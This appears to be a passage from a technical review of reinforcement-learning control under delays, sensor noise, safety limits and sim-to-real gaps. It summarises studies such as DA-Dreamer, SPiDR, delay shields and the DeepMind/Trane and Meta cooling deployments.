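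The *conservative agent* treats every delay as the longest possible. If no delay exceeds five steps, the agent uses each state exactly five steps after the machine produced it, even if it arrived sooner. In the meantime, it keeps acting on older states and the queue of actions. The learning algorithm therefore faces a constant delay of five steps, so BPQL or VDPO can run unchanged.

In simulation, BPQL with this addition scored about the same under random delays as ordinary BPQL did under a constant delay equal to the longest random delay. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the undelayed score is 100%, it averaged 91% with delays of up to 5 steps and 81% with delays of up to 10.

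The conservative agent ignores fresh information. When delays are spread evenly between 1 and 20 steps, it always acts on states 20 steps old, although the average delay is 10.5. On the pendulum, this version of BPQL scored 567, while a step-by-step predictor that used each state as soon as the ordering assumption allowed scored 934. The conservative method also needs a firm upper limit on the delay. If 99% of messages arrive within 3 steps and the rest take up to 20, the agent must still act on states 20 steps old. Lost messages have no maximum delay, so a controller on an unreliable network needs a separate rule for them.

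### Filtering observations that arrive out of order

If each observation shows the whole state, an older one adds nothing once a newer one has arrived. A single camera image, however, doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so a late image from two steps earlier can still be useful. Karamzade and colleagues designed a filter for this case. It uses a *world model*, a network trained to predict how a scene develops, which can move its estimate forward either with an observation or without one. At each step the agent does the following:

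1. Add the newly arrived observations to a buffer, sorted by the time at which the sensor took them.
2. Go back to the last moment up to which no observation is missing.
3. Move forward from there to the present. Where an observation exists, use it to correct the estimate, and where none has arrived, rely on the prediction alone.
4. Choose an action from the estimate of the present.

If an agent at time 10 has every observation up to time 7 and the one from time 9, it predicts the state at time 8, uses the observation from time 9 to correct its estimate for that time, and then predicts the state at time 10. If the observation from time 8 arrives at time 11, the agent returns to its estimate for time 7 and repeats the calculation with the new observation included. The agent needs to know when each observation was taken, but not how late the missing ones will be.

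Karamzade and colleagues built the filter into Dreamer, a leading algorithm that learns from a world model, to make DA-Dreamer. They tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images and episodes of 50 steps. With delays of around 20 steps, DA-Dreamer pressed a button in 91% of episodes, compared with 12% for an agent that used only the latest image. It reached a target in 100%, compared with 25%, and slid a plate to its goal in 45%, compared with 5%. With delays of up to five steps, an agent that paused until a new image arrived failed almost completely on three of four tasks, partly because pausing used up its 50 steps.

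Results on the standard MuJoCo robots were more mixed. With delays of up to 20 steps, DA-Dreamer scored 2,959 on the half-cheetah, against 4,243 for the best competing method. On the hopper it scored 1,714, while a simpler version of Dreamer that received the late observations as a plain stack scored 2,982. DA-Dreamer was clearly better on the humanoid, which has far more readings to combine. Each observation in these tests showed the full state, so the filter had less missing information to recover.

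The filter lets an agent benefit when messages arrive early, which a conservative agent set for 20 steps can't do. After training with delays of 0 to 20 steps, DA-Dreamer scored much higher when the test delays were 0 to 10, and only slightly lower when they were 10 to 20. An engineer can also add the filter to an agent trained without delay. With test delays of up to 10 steps, such an agent scored about as well on the humanoid as one trained with delay, but only about half as well on the half-cheetah.

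### Delay from the policy's own computation

The agent's own computation also takes time, and a method for handling delay can add to that time. For the half-cheetah with a 128-step delay, *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* reports that two step-by-step predictors needed 15 ms and 27 ms for each decision, while DFBT needed about 4 ms at any delay. All three are fast enough for the half-cheetah, whose controller acts every 50 ms. The hopper's controller acts every 8 ms, so a predictor that takes 27 ms would add more than three steps to the delay it is meant to correct. MuJoCo scores don't normally reflect this added delay, because the simulator pauses while the policy computes. DA-Dreamer's filter can also add to the delay, because its computation per step grows in proportion to the longest delay.

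Computation rarely takes a whole number of steps. Liotet and colleagues show that the augmented state can handle these fractional delays if we round up the number of stored actions. For example, a policy that needs 50 ms on a machine that acts every 20 ms has a delay of 2.5 steps, so its augmented state needs three past actions.

Vision-language-action models, such as the π0.5 model in the RobustRLlib tests, are often too slow to compute a new action for every control step, so they produce a *chunk* of many actions at once. If the model starts on the next chunk only after the robot finishes the current one, the robot has to stop and wait. If the model starts early and the robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, the two chunks may not fit together. For example, the arm may be moving around the left of an obstacle when the new chunk sends it around the right, making it jerk.

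*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with real-time chunking, in which the model computes the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one. If the robot performs an action every 20 ms and the model needs 100 ms to compute a chunk, the robot will carry out five more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method fixes those five actions as the start of the new chunk, and the model fills in the rest to match, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a picture. Like the action queue in an augmented state, the five fixed actions give the policy the actions the robot will take between the policy's last observation and its next decision.

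The method needs no retraining and works with policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, two related techniques that turn random noise into an output. Black and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks and on six tasks with real two-armed robots, which provide the main hardware evidence for this group of methods. They report that the robots completed tasks faster and kept high success rates in precise work, such as lighting a match, despite long computation times.

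Real-time chunking makes the movement continuous, but the robot still reacts late. If an object slips just after the camera takes an image, the chunk being computed from that image doesn't account for the slip. The model can use a new image only when it starts the next chunk, and computing that chunk takes another 100 ms. The robot may therefore take nearly 200 ms to respond.

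## Do the methods still work when limits, noise and delay occur together?

The methods only partly work when limits, noise and delay occur together. A constrained policy that stays within its safety limit when sensor readings are exact can exceed it many times over when they are slightly wrong, and a policy that meets the limit in simulation may not meet it on the real machine. Researchers have adapted constrained learning and safety filters to handle several pairs of these problems, usually with some loss of reward, but their experiments rarely combine more than two.

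### Limits and false readings

Suppose the cart earns more reward the faster it drives but must not exceed 2 m/s. A good policy drives at just under 2 m/s. If the speed sensor reads 0.1 m/s too low, this policy speeds up to almost 2.1 m/s, which earns more reward and breaks the limit at every step.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit, which means it must exceed that limit. They prove that, when tempting policies exist, the best policy within the limit has an average cost exactly at the limit. If its average cost were lower, it could earn more reward by following a tempting policy in a small share of episodes without exceeding the limit. It therefore has no margin, and any false reading that raises its average cost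 puts it over the limit.

Like the adversary in the state-adversarial MDP, their two attacks pick a false state ŝ from the permitted set B(s):

cost attack: choose the ŝ in B(s) that maximises the average of Q_C(s, a), with a drawn from π(ŝ)
reward attack: choose the ŝ in B(s) that maximises the average of Q_R(s, a), with a drawn from π(ŝ)

Q_C(s, a) and Q_R(s, a) are the expected future cost and reward after taking action a in the true state s. The cost attack looks for the false reading that leads the policy to the action with the highest Q_C, and the reward attack does the same for Q_R. If the reward attack raises the return above that of the best policy within the cost budget, the attacked policy must be over budget, and is called "tempting". A team that monitors only reward would see higher reward than usual and no sign of the violation.

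Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on policies trained with the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian to control a simulated car, drone and four-legged ant. In the "run" task, the robot had to move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the "circle" task, it had to circle without leaving a safe zone. The attacks could change each reading by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two. The table gives the average reward with true readings, followed by the cost with true readings, under the cost attack and under the reward attack. The robust policies were trained against the reward attack.

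| Task | Ordinary policy: reward | Ordinary policy: costs | Robust policy: reward | Robust policy: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 0.2 / 184 / 184 | 498 | 0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 0 / 79 / 79 | 226 | 0 / 3.6 / 6.6 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 1.3 / 66 / 121 | 596 | 0 / 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 1.3 / 39 / 89 | 275 | 0 / 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 4.6 / 24 / 20 | 358 | 0.5 / 6.8 / 2.4 |
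| Ant, circle | 187 | 4.5 / 67 / 81 | 123 | 0.5 / 5.7 / 3.0 |

On the car's run task, the reward attack raised the reward by 11% and the cost from nearly zero to 184. It raised the reward on four of the six tasks. On the other two, car circling and drone circling, the reward fell sharply, so the attack would have been easy to notice there.

An older attack, which changes the policy's action as much as possible, lowered rewards but barely increased safety violations. On the car's circle task, it caused fewer violations than random errors did, probably because a robot that performs badly also stays away from the limit. A team that tests a constrained policy only with attacks designed to ruin its performance could therefore wrongly conclude that the policy is safe.

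The robust training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy on the false readings that one of the attacks chooses, and record the reward and cost.
2. Update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier as usual. The budget now applies to the cost under attack.
3. Update the estimates of Q_C and Q_R that the attack uses, and gradually let it change the readings by more.

This reduced the cost under either attack to below 7 on every task, but the policies lost 11% to 49% of their reward when the readings were true. Part of that loss came from keeping a safety margin that the ordinary policies lacked. Training on random errors didn't give the same protection. On the car's run task, the cost attack still produced a cost of 184. The smoothness penalty from SA-PPO reduced that cost to 14, but it didn't help on the ant's run task.

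The costs in the table are close to a worst case, because the adversary has access to the true state and a good estimate of the cost of every action, whereas a noisy sensor errs in both directions. A constant bias of the same size is more worrying than noise because it could push the policy towards the limit at every step, as the slow speed reading does for the cart.

### Limits on a machine that differs from the simulator

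A *robust* CMDP applies the worst-case objective to both the reward and the budget:

maximise over π: the minimum over p in 𝒫 of J_R(π, p)
subject to: the maximum over p in 𝒫 of J_C(π, p) ≤ d

The worst case for reward can differ from the worst case for cost, so a learner must track both. A sticky floor may be worst for the cart's reward because it slows the cart, while a slippery floor is worst for its cost because it lengthens the stopping distance. The limit holds on the real machine only if the uncertainty set 𝒫 includes that machine's dynamics, or dynamics at least as bad.

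*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2020 work of Mankowitz and colleagues as one of the first practical treatments of this problem with deep networks. A later method, Queeney and Benosman's RAMU, trains in a single simulator and gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future reward and cost. It has no formal safety guarantee, and it works only if the extra weight is large enough to cover the difference between the simulator and the machine.

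SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) starts from ordinary domain randomisation, which can keep the average simulated cost within budget while the real cost exceeds it. As and colleagues prove how large the excess can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × average gap

The gap is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real machine would produce, and L limits how sharply future cost changes with the state. Nobody can measure the gap without data from the machine, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the simulators disagree:

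1. Run the policy in a simulator with randomly drawn physics.
2. At each step, try the same action from the same state in several other randomised simulators.
3. Add up the variances of the predicted next states to get the disagreement v.
4. Add λv to the cost of the step, where λ is a fixed weight, and train with any constrained learner.

If the cart's simulators differ only in brake strength, their predictions differ only when the cart brakes. The penalty for this disagreement grows with the square of the braking force. Stopping at half force takes twice as many steps, each with a quarter of the penalty, so the total penalty is about half as large. A cart trained with SPiDR would therefore brake earlier and more gently, which also leaves more room to stop if the brakes turn out to be weak.

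SPiDR assumes that the real machine is fairly close to the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions can agree and all be wrong. In a simulation of such a case, As and colleagues trained a race car without tyre forces and then tested it with them. SPiDR was the only method they tried that stayed within budget. Domain randomisation exceeded the budget even when they widened the range of throttle strengths in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

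SPiDR and domain randomisation were also tested on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid obstacles and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to keep its joints out of the outer quarter of their range. SPiDR stayed within its cost budget on both machines, while domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. SPiDR's car also did better at its task, because the faster policies from domain randomisation often overshot the target. Setting the budget to zero in simulation, an obvious and simple alternative, didn't keep the real car within its limit.

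On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison puts RAMU at a disadvantage because it was trained with its default settings and without randomised physics. As and colleagues suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomisation could help. On the four simulated tasks they took from the Real-World RL Suite, the two methods performed about equally well.

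These tests are small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1, and their budgets limit expected cost. For the real machine, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it until the cost approaches the budget, but the first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough.

Both hardware tests had good sensors. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and As and colleagues chose joint angles for the Go1's limit partly because the robot measures them reliably. The tests therefore combined a safety limit with unfamiliar physics, but not with the sensor errors that the attacks above exploit.

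### When a lower-level controller lags behind

Many robots have two layers of control. On a quadrotor, a policy may choose how far to tilt, and a faster conventional controller drives the motors to reach that tilt. Training is quicker if the simulator assumes the quadrotor tilts instantly, but the real tilt always lags a little, and this lag can carry the quadrotor across a limit.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound the damage. If the policy stays safe in the simplified simulator with probability at least 1 − δ, then on the full machine

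probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − L/(1−α) × (e₀ + βD)

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error, α is the share of the error that remains after one step, and β is the error that each unit of change in the command adds. D is the total change in the commands over the whole flight, and L measures how much a wrong tilt changes the next position and speed.

With δ = 0.01, α = β = 0.5, no initial error, and an L of 0.01 per degree, the guaranteed probability of safety falls by one percentage point for every degree of commanded change. A flight whose commands change by 20° in total is safe with a probability of at least 79%. Tilting by 10° and back five times adds up to 100°, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The bound is more useful as a design rule favouring a fast inner controller and smooth commands than as a certificate for a long flight.

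### Limits on a machine that keeps changing

SPiDR's policy stops learning before deployment. If a machine later changes too much for any fixed policy, the agent has to learn again without forgetting its limits. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They assume that changes are abrupt and large, that their timing is known, and that meeting the safety budget on average is enough.

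In one simulated test, the half-cheetah had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps it lost a leg or got one back. In another, a robot arm worked through a series of tasks, such as closing a drawer, without tipping a mug of coffee.

The main method, Safe EWC, builds on *elastic weight consolidation*, which estimates how important each network parameter was after each task and penalises later changes to the important ones. Safe EWC also subtracts 5 times the cost from the reward. In the table, "forgetting" is the reward the agent has lost when an earlier condition returns, relative to the reward it had gained by learning. For the arm, forgetting is calculated from the success rate instead, and the table omits it.

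| Method | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

CPO kept costs low on the half-cheetah but had the most forgetting, and consolidation without a cost term barely reduced violations. Safe EWC did well on both cost and forgetting there, but its cost varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 452) that its lead over CPO is uncertain. On the arm, Safe EWC had the lowest cost in the table but completed only 14% of tasks. The fixed penalty of 5 was evidently too high for that task, an example of the known difficulty of choosing α by hand.

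The speed limit also makes the half-cheetah an easy test of whether an agent remembers its constraints because, as Coursey and colleagues point out, a poor policy usually runs too slowly to break the limit. On a machine that must act to stay safe, such as a quadrotor, forgetting a skill could cause a violation. The costs in the table also accumulated while the agent was learning, so on real equipment they would be real violations.

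### Shields for late observations

Alves Neto counts safe RL with explicit constraints as one of five families of methods for handling delay. The most direct example is a shield that accounts for everything that could have happened since its last observation.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The shield has the last state that arrived and the actions sent since, but no information about what other vehicles or people have done since then. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whatever they did and whatever they do next.

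Solving this game directly takes far too long, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore use an incremental algorithm:

1. Find the states from which the agent can stay safe without delay.
2. Discard all other states, and solve the game again for a delay of one step.
3. Discard the states that are no longer safe, and continue up to the longest delay expected.

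Discarding states is valid because an agent that can't stay safe with a short delay can't do so with a longer one either.

In the cart example, the shield permits fewer actions as the delay grows. Suppose the shield's estimate puts the cart 0.7 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, but each step of delay adds as much as 10 cm of uncertainty about how far it has rolled. Without delay, the shield permits coasting or any amount of braking. With one step of delay, the cart might be at 0.6 m, so it must brake at 1.9 m/s² or more. With two steps, it might be at 0.5 m, and the shield permits only full braking. With three steps, it might be at 0.4 m, where no action is sure to keep it from hitting the wall, so the shield should have intervened earlier.

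When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield must choose a replacement without knowing the exact current state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues list all the states the system may have reached, score each one, and choose the action with the best average score. One version scores a state by how many moves it is from danger, and another by how much delay it can tolerate. The two versions chose the same replacement in most cases, and the first takes less computation.

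The shields were tested in the driving simulator CARLA and in a grid world where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child that chased it. The scores and interventions below are averages over 100 grid-world games of 2,000 steps each, using the version of the shield that takes less computation. The last row gives the time needed to compute a shield that protects pedestrians at a crossing in CARLA.

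| Delay (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Time to compute the pedestrian shield (seconds) | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures. In the CARLA driving simulator, where a step lasts half a second, the shield allowed for a pedestrian moving 1 m per step. After three steps the pedestrian could be 3 m closer than when last seen, so the car had to brake earlier, often when there turned out to be no danger.

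The shielded cars had no collisions in any test. However, the pedestrian shield sometimes had no safe action available, because its model divides positions and speeds into coarse cells. No violation followed, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover those cases. The tests used CARLA's standard driver, altered to be reckless, so they don't show how a learned policy behaves behind such a shield.

Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, presents its work as enabling deployment under real-world conditions, but its driving tests took place in simulators. Its shields also assume that each observation is exact when it arrives and that no delay exceeds a known maximum.

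### The braking cart with late and noisy readings

Without those assumptions, the margins add up. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 0.5 m to stop. If the distance reading is 0.1 s old, the cart has moved up to 0.2 m closer since the sensor took it. If the reading can also be 5 cm too long, the filter must start braking when the sensor reports

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75 m

Errors in speed and braking power make this worse. Suppose the speed reading can be 0.1 m/s too low and the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s² instead of 4. The stopping distance becomes 2.1²/6 = 0.735 m, and the cart covers 0.21 m in 0.1 s. The table gives the reported distance, in metres, at which the filter must apply full braking:

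| Age of the reading | Exact reading | Distance may be 5 cm too long | Speed and brakes uncertain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 s | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 s | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| 0.3 s | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.42 |

With a reading 0.1 s old and every other fault present, the cart needs twice the distance of an ideal cart.

A filter that stores its own past commands can recover much of this. If the cart has coasted at 2 m/s for 0.1 s, the filter can subtract 0.2 m from the reading and act on the result. However, any error in the speed reading causes an error in the predicted distance that grows with the delay. A speed error of 0.1 m/s adds 1 cm after 0.1 s and 3 cm after 0.3 s. Prediction also helps much less if the obstacle is a person, because the cart's commands contain no information about where the person has gone.

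### Which combinations researchers have tested

The main experiments combine different subsets of these problems. In the table, "changed physics" means the machine differs from the one used in training or varies during training.

| Study | Limits | Changed physics | Noisy or false readings | Delay | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, combined benchmark | no | yes | yes | yes | simulation |
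| Liu and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | simulation |
| As and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | simulation, race car, Go1 |
| Coursey and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | simulation |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes | simulation |

The safety test in RobustRLlib also combines a limit with delay, since its humanoid had to stay upright while its actions arrived late. No experiment in the table counts limit violations while readings are both noisy and late, so these experiments can't show whether the margins simply add up, as they nearly do for the cart, or whether a learned policy fails much sooner. The benchmark by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gives some reason to fear the second outcome, because the learners lost much of their reward when individually mild disturbances were combined.

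The Real-World RL Suite can already be used to test the combination, since it includes safety limits, sensor noise and delays for the same robots. As and colleagues used the suite's safety limits on four tasks, but the disturbances they added were physical, such as a longer pole or weaker motors. Repeating those runs with late readings, with noisy readings and with both would show how many more violations the combination causes than either alone.

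## What did teams do when they ran learned controllers on real equipment?

Teams that ran learned controllers on real equipment mostly relied on the existing control system for safety. They gave the policy a limited set of decisions, wrote rules by hand for effects too slow for it to predict, and caught bad sensor readings with ordinary data checks. Much of the detailed evidence comes from cooling, where learned controllers have run for weeks or months in working buildings and data centres.

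Trials of learned controllers on real equipment are still uncommon. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, cites a count by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of RL studies on building control had tested the controller in a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports a similar gap between research and deployment in data centres, and notes that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated results.

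### Two chiller plants

DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, tested a learned controller at two sites. One was a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

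A chiller plant cools water that circulates through a building and picks up heat, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. A rule-based controller, the *Sequence of Operations*, selects which machines run and gives each one a *setpoint*, a target such as a water temperature. Each machine's own controller then adjusts the machine to reach its setpoint. The learned agent, BCOOLER, chose the setpoints in place of these rules and did not change the machines' own controllers.

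Every five minutes, the agent went through these steps:

1. Read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running.
2. List up to 100,000 possible actions. Each consists of 12 values, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, and has to satisfy 59 fixed rules.
3. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use of each action and its effect on 24 measured quantities that have limits.
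4. Reject any action that might push one of these quantities past its limit.
5. Pick the best remaining action, counting uncertainty about its energy use against it.

For a quantity with an upper limit u, an action passes step 4 if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their spread (standard deviation), and α was set to 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the networks predict 44.3 °F on average with a spread of 0.5 °F, the sum is 44.8 °F and the action passes. With a spread of 1 °F the sum is 45.3 °F, so the agent rejects it.

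The agent explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day. In these cases it favoured actions whose energy use was uncertain, because it would learn more from trying them. These actions had to pass the same checks as its other actions.

This safety filter uses learned predictions instead of a model of the machine, and it has no proof of safety. Luo and colleagues claim only that the plant stays within its limits if the predictions are correct. The spread between the ten networks' predictions doesn't reveal every error, because networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

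Luo and colleagues used neither CPO nor a Lagrangian method. They found it very hard to get the people who run the plants to specify penalties for violations. They also avoided a policy network, since getting one to satisfy so many constraints would have needed careful tuning. A Lagrangian method finds the penalty automatically, but it has to run policies that exceed the budget along the way, which makes it a poor fit for a working plant that produces fewer than 300 samples a day.

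### Why old logs were poor teachers

The team had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller and no accurate simulator of the plants. The records showed competent control, but many of the settings hardly ever changed because the controller followed fixed rules.

Networks trained on these records could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's load alone. Their predictions often did not depend on the actions at all, so they were useless for choosing between actions. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem, because leaving out a setting that never changes does not make predictions less accurate.

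Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on what engineers knew about the plant. When the load is low, for example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one, so a network's predicted energy use should rise when the number of chillers goes from one to two. The team decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by testing it against a few dozen such relationships. To pass the tests, they chose the inputs for each group of predictions by hand, sometimes accepting a larger average error.

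They also trained the networks only on data from periods when the agent was in control. The rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data, but the agent's data was more varied. They retrained the networks every day on all the data the agent had collected so far.

### How the trials measured the savings

The agent and the rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. This is a fairly strong design, because both controllers faced roughly the same weather and weekly routine.

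Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, so savings could be larger at an average plant. But the agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when machines run close to capacity and the agent has few choices. A plant that is nearly always busy would probably save less than these two did.

Savings grew as the trial went on. This may be because the agent was learning, but the team also fixed software during the trial, and the weather became cooler. The results also can't show which parts of the system mattered, because the team did not test versions with parts removed. Testing a version without the exploration step, for example, would have taken weeks of extra running time.

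### How often the plants broke their limits

Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that the savings were achieved "while satisfying system constraints", but their detailed results are weaker. The agent kept the measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. They report this as an average for each constraint over one of the trials. As with any expected-cost constraint, an average doesn't show how bad the worst hour was.

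Only the 59 rules on actions were hard constraints. The agent could always obey them because it could check an action before sending it. Whether it stayed within the 24 limits on measured quantities depended on future conditions, including the weather, and the plants' managers accepted small violations.

Some violations happened because the limits were wrong. The managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had described the same problem in 2019. One temperature limit turned out to be a nested formula of six other values, some measured and some chosen by a manager. Other limits were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too, and sometimes the rules conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action.

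The team found many of these mistakes by comparing the two controllers. When the rule-based controller did something the agent was not allowed to do, they worked with Trane to relax the constraint. This is reasonable when experts review each change, but it could also weaken a limit that the rule-based controller should not have broken.

Conventional safeguards stayed in place throughout. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment. The rule-based controller took over again if a violation exceeded a set tolerance or if the agent found no permitted action. Either team could switch the agent off, and a Trane operator had to switch it back on by hand.

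### Slow effects and faulty sensors

The agent handled delay with networks that learned to predict the highest or lowest value each quantity with a safety limit would reach in the next 15 minutes, rather than with an augmented state. If an action makes the water temperature peak after ten minutes, the peak falls within this window and counts against the action. The team didn't need to know the exact length of each delay, as long as it was under 15 minutes.

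To limit wear, one constraint allowed chillers to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, a controller must therefore know whether the others can supply enough cooling for the next two hours, and a 15-minute prediction is too short to show this. Luo and colleagues set the number of chillers with rules based on engineering knowledge and past data, and left the other choices to the learned model. They also didn't let the agent choose the order in which the chillers take turns, because that order can change only every few weeks.

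Computation could also have caused delays. The agent had one minute to turn new readings into a decision. Even a coarse search of all the settings would have checked about ten million combinations, so the program applied the fixed rules as it built the list and discarded combinations that broke them early on.

At the first site, the team found missing data, impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and readings in the wrong units. They reconstructed some values from other measurements and dropped what they couldn't repair. They put the problems into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker to prepare. During live control, the software filled short gaps with recent readings. It caught many faults automatically, but the team discovered others only by watching the agent closely or asking why the building system had switched it off.

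The agent learned by itself to correct for one kind of sensor bias. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, and the 45 °F limit applied to the main sensor. Setting the chiller to 45 °F produced a main reading of 43 °F, which wasted energy. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to 45 °F.

This works because the two sensors can be compared, but the comparison doesn't show which one is right. If the main sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the agent would have delivered water 2 °F over the limit and recorded no violation. Recalibrating a sensor can also cause problems, because its readings jump and networks trained mostly on older data will probably keep applying the old correction for some time.

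### Data centres: a simulator at Meta, logs in China

In 2021, Meta began piloting a reinforcement-learning policy for cooling at one of its data-centre regions. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the policy sets how much air the supply fans deliver, while the building management system continues to control the other equipment. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator, starting from recorded conditions and adding ones the site had never experienced. Training in a simulator avoids the problem of logs that contain too few different actions, as long as the simulator is accurate.

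Meta reports that fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% on average over about three years, and that temperatures never left their permitted range under the policy. It also reports that it was extending the method to its other existing data centres in September 2024. Meta doesn't explain how it calculated what the old controller would have used.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms, without a simulator. The rooms are in a commercial data centre in China that hosts the servers of a large video-sharing website, and each has 10 or 11 air-cooling units. Every five minutes, the policy sets the fan speed and the opening of the cold-water valve on each unit it controls.

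The main limit was that the air entering the servers should stay below 25 °C. Zhan and colleagues put it into the reward as a penalty that grows smoothly with the temperature T:

penalty = β × ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

The penalty is 0.13β at 23 °C, 0.69β at 25 °C and 2.13β at 27 °C. It starts to rise before the limit, which encourages the policy to keep some distance from it. Constrained policy optimisation is meant to replace this simple approach of using a fixed weight β, but the approach worked here with little tuning. On a small test installation, multiplying β by 5 or 10 made little difference to energy use, and the temperature stayed within its limit each time.

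A fixed penalty probably suits server rooms better than robots. Temperatures in the production rooms stayed well below 25 °C, so the policy could save energy without operating near the limit. The choice of algorithm still mattered on the test installation, where the limit was a stricter 22 °C. Two other learning methods, CCA and CQL, exceeded that limit, while the new method had no violations in six-hour runs at three different loads.

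To deal with noise, Zhan and colleagues removed faulty readings and averaged the policy's last five outputs before sending a command. Those outputs are two steps old on average, so the smoothing adds about ten minutes of lag, which is acceptable in a server room but would be too long for a balancing robot.

The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them, while conventional controllers ran any remaining units. Over more than 2,000 hours of experiments in 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the temperature limit and measured efficiency gains of 14% to 21%.

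The evidence for the upper end of that range is weaker. The researchers calculated the gains of 20% and 21% by comparing periods of about 55 and 24 hours under the learned policy in the autumn with conventional control on two days in May. Measurements before and after they switched controllers in the autumn also show a clear improvement, but they didn't alternate the controllers daily, as was done in the DeepMind trials. In the longest comparison, the policy ran for 14 days, followed by the conventional controller for 14 days.

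The percentages also cover only the units inside the rooms. In one room, those units' power use fell from about 37 kW to 30 kW, while the servers used roughly 600 kW. The policy tended to run the fans more slowly and open the water valves slightly wider, which could in principle shift work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water.

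### A hotel where the agent only gives advice

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a more cautious approach in *From Data to Valves*. Their agent runs in *shadow mode* on 104 air-conditioning units. It computes a recommended position for each unit's cold-water valve every five minutes, which the system records while the existing controller continues to move the valves.

The first version by Ali and colleagues had the same problem with logs as the chiller trials. It trained in a simulator built from the building's records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the old controller opened them in response to the heat. On some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern but not the cooling effect of opening the valve. The team abandoned the simulator, and the new version learns every night from the building's recorded data. An added term keeps each new policy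 close to the previous one, much like a trust region.

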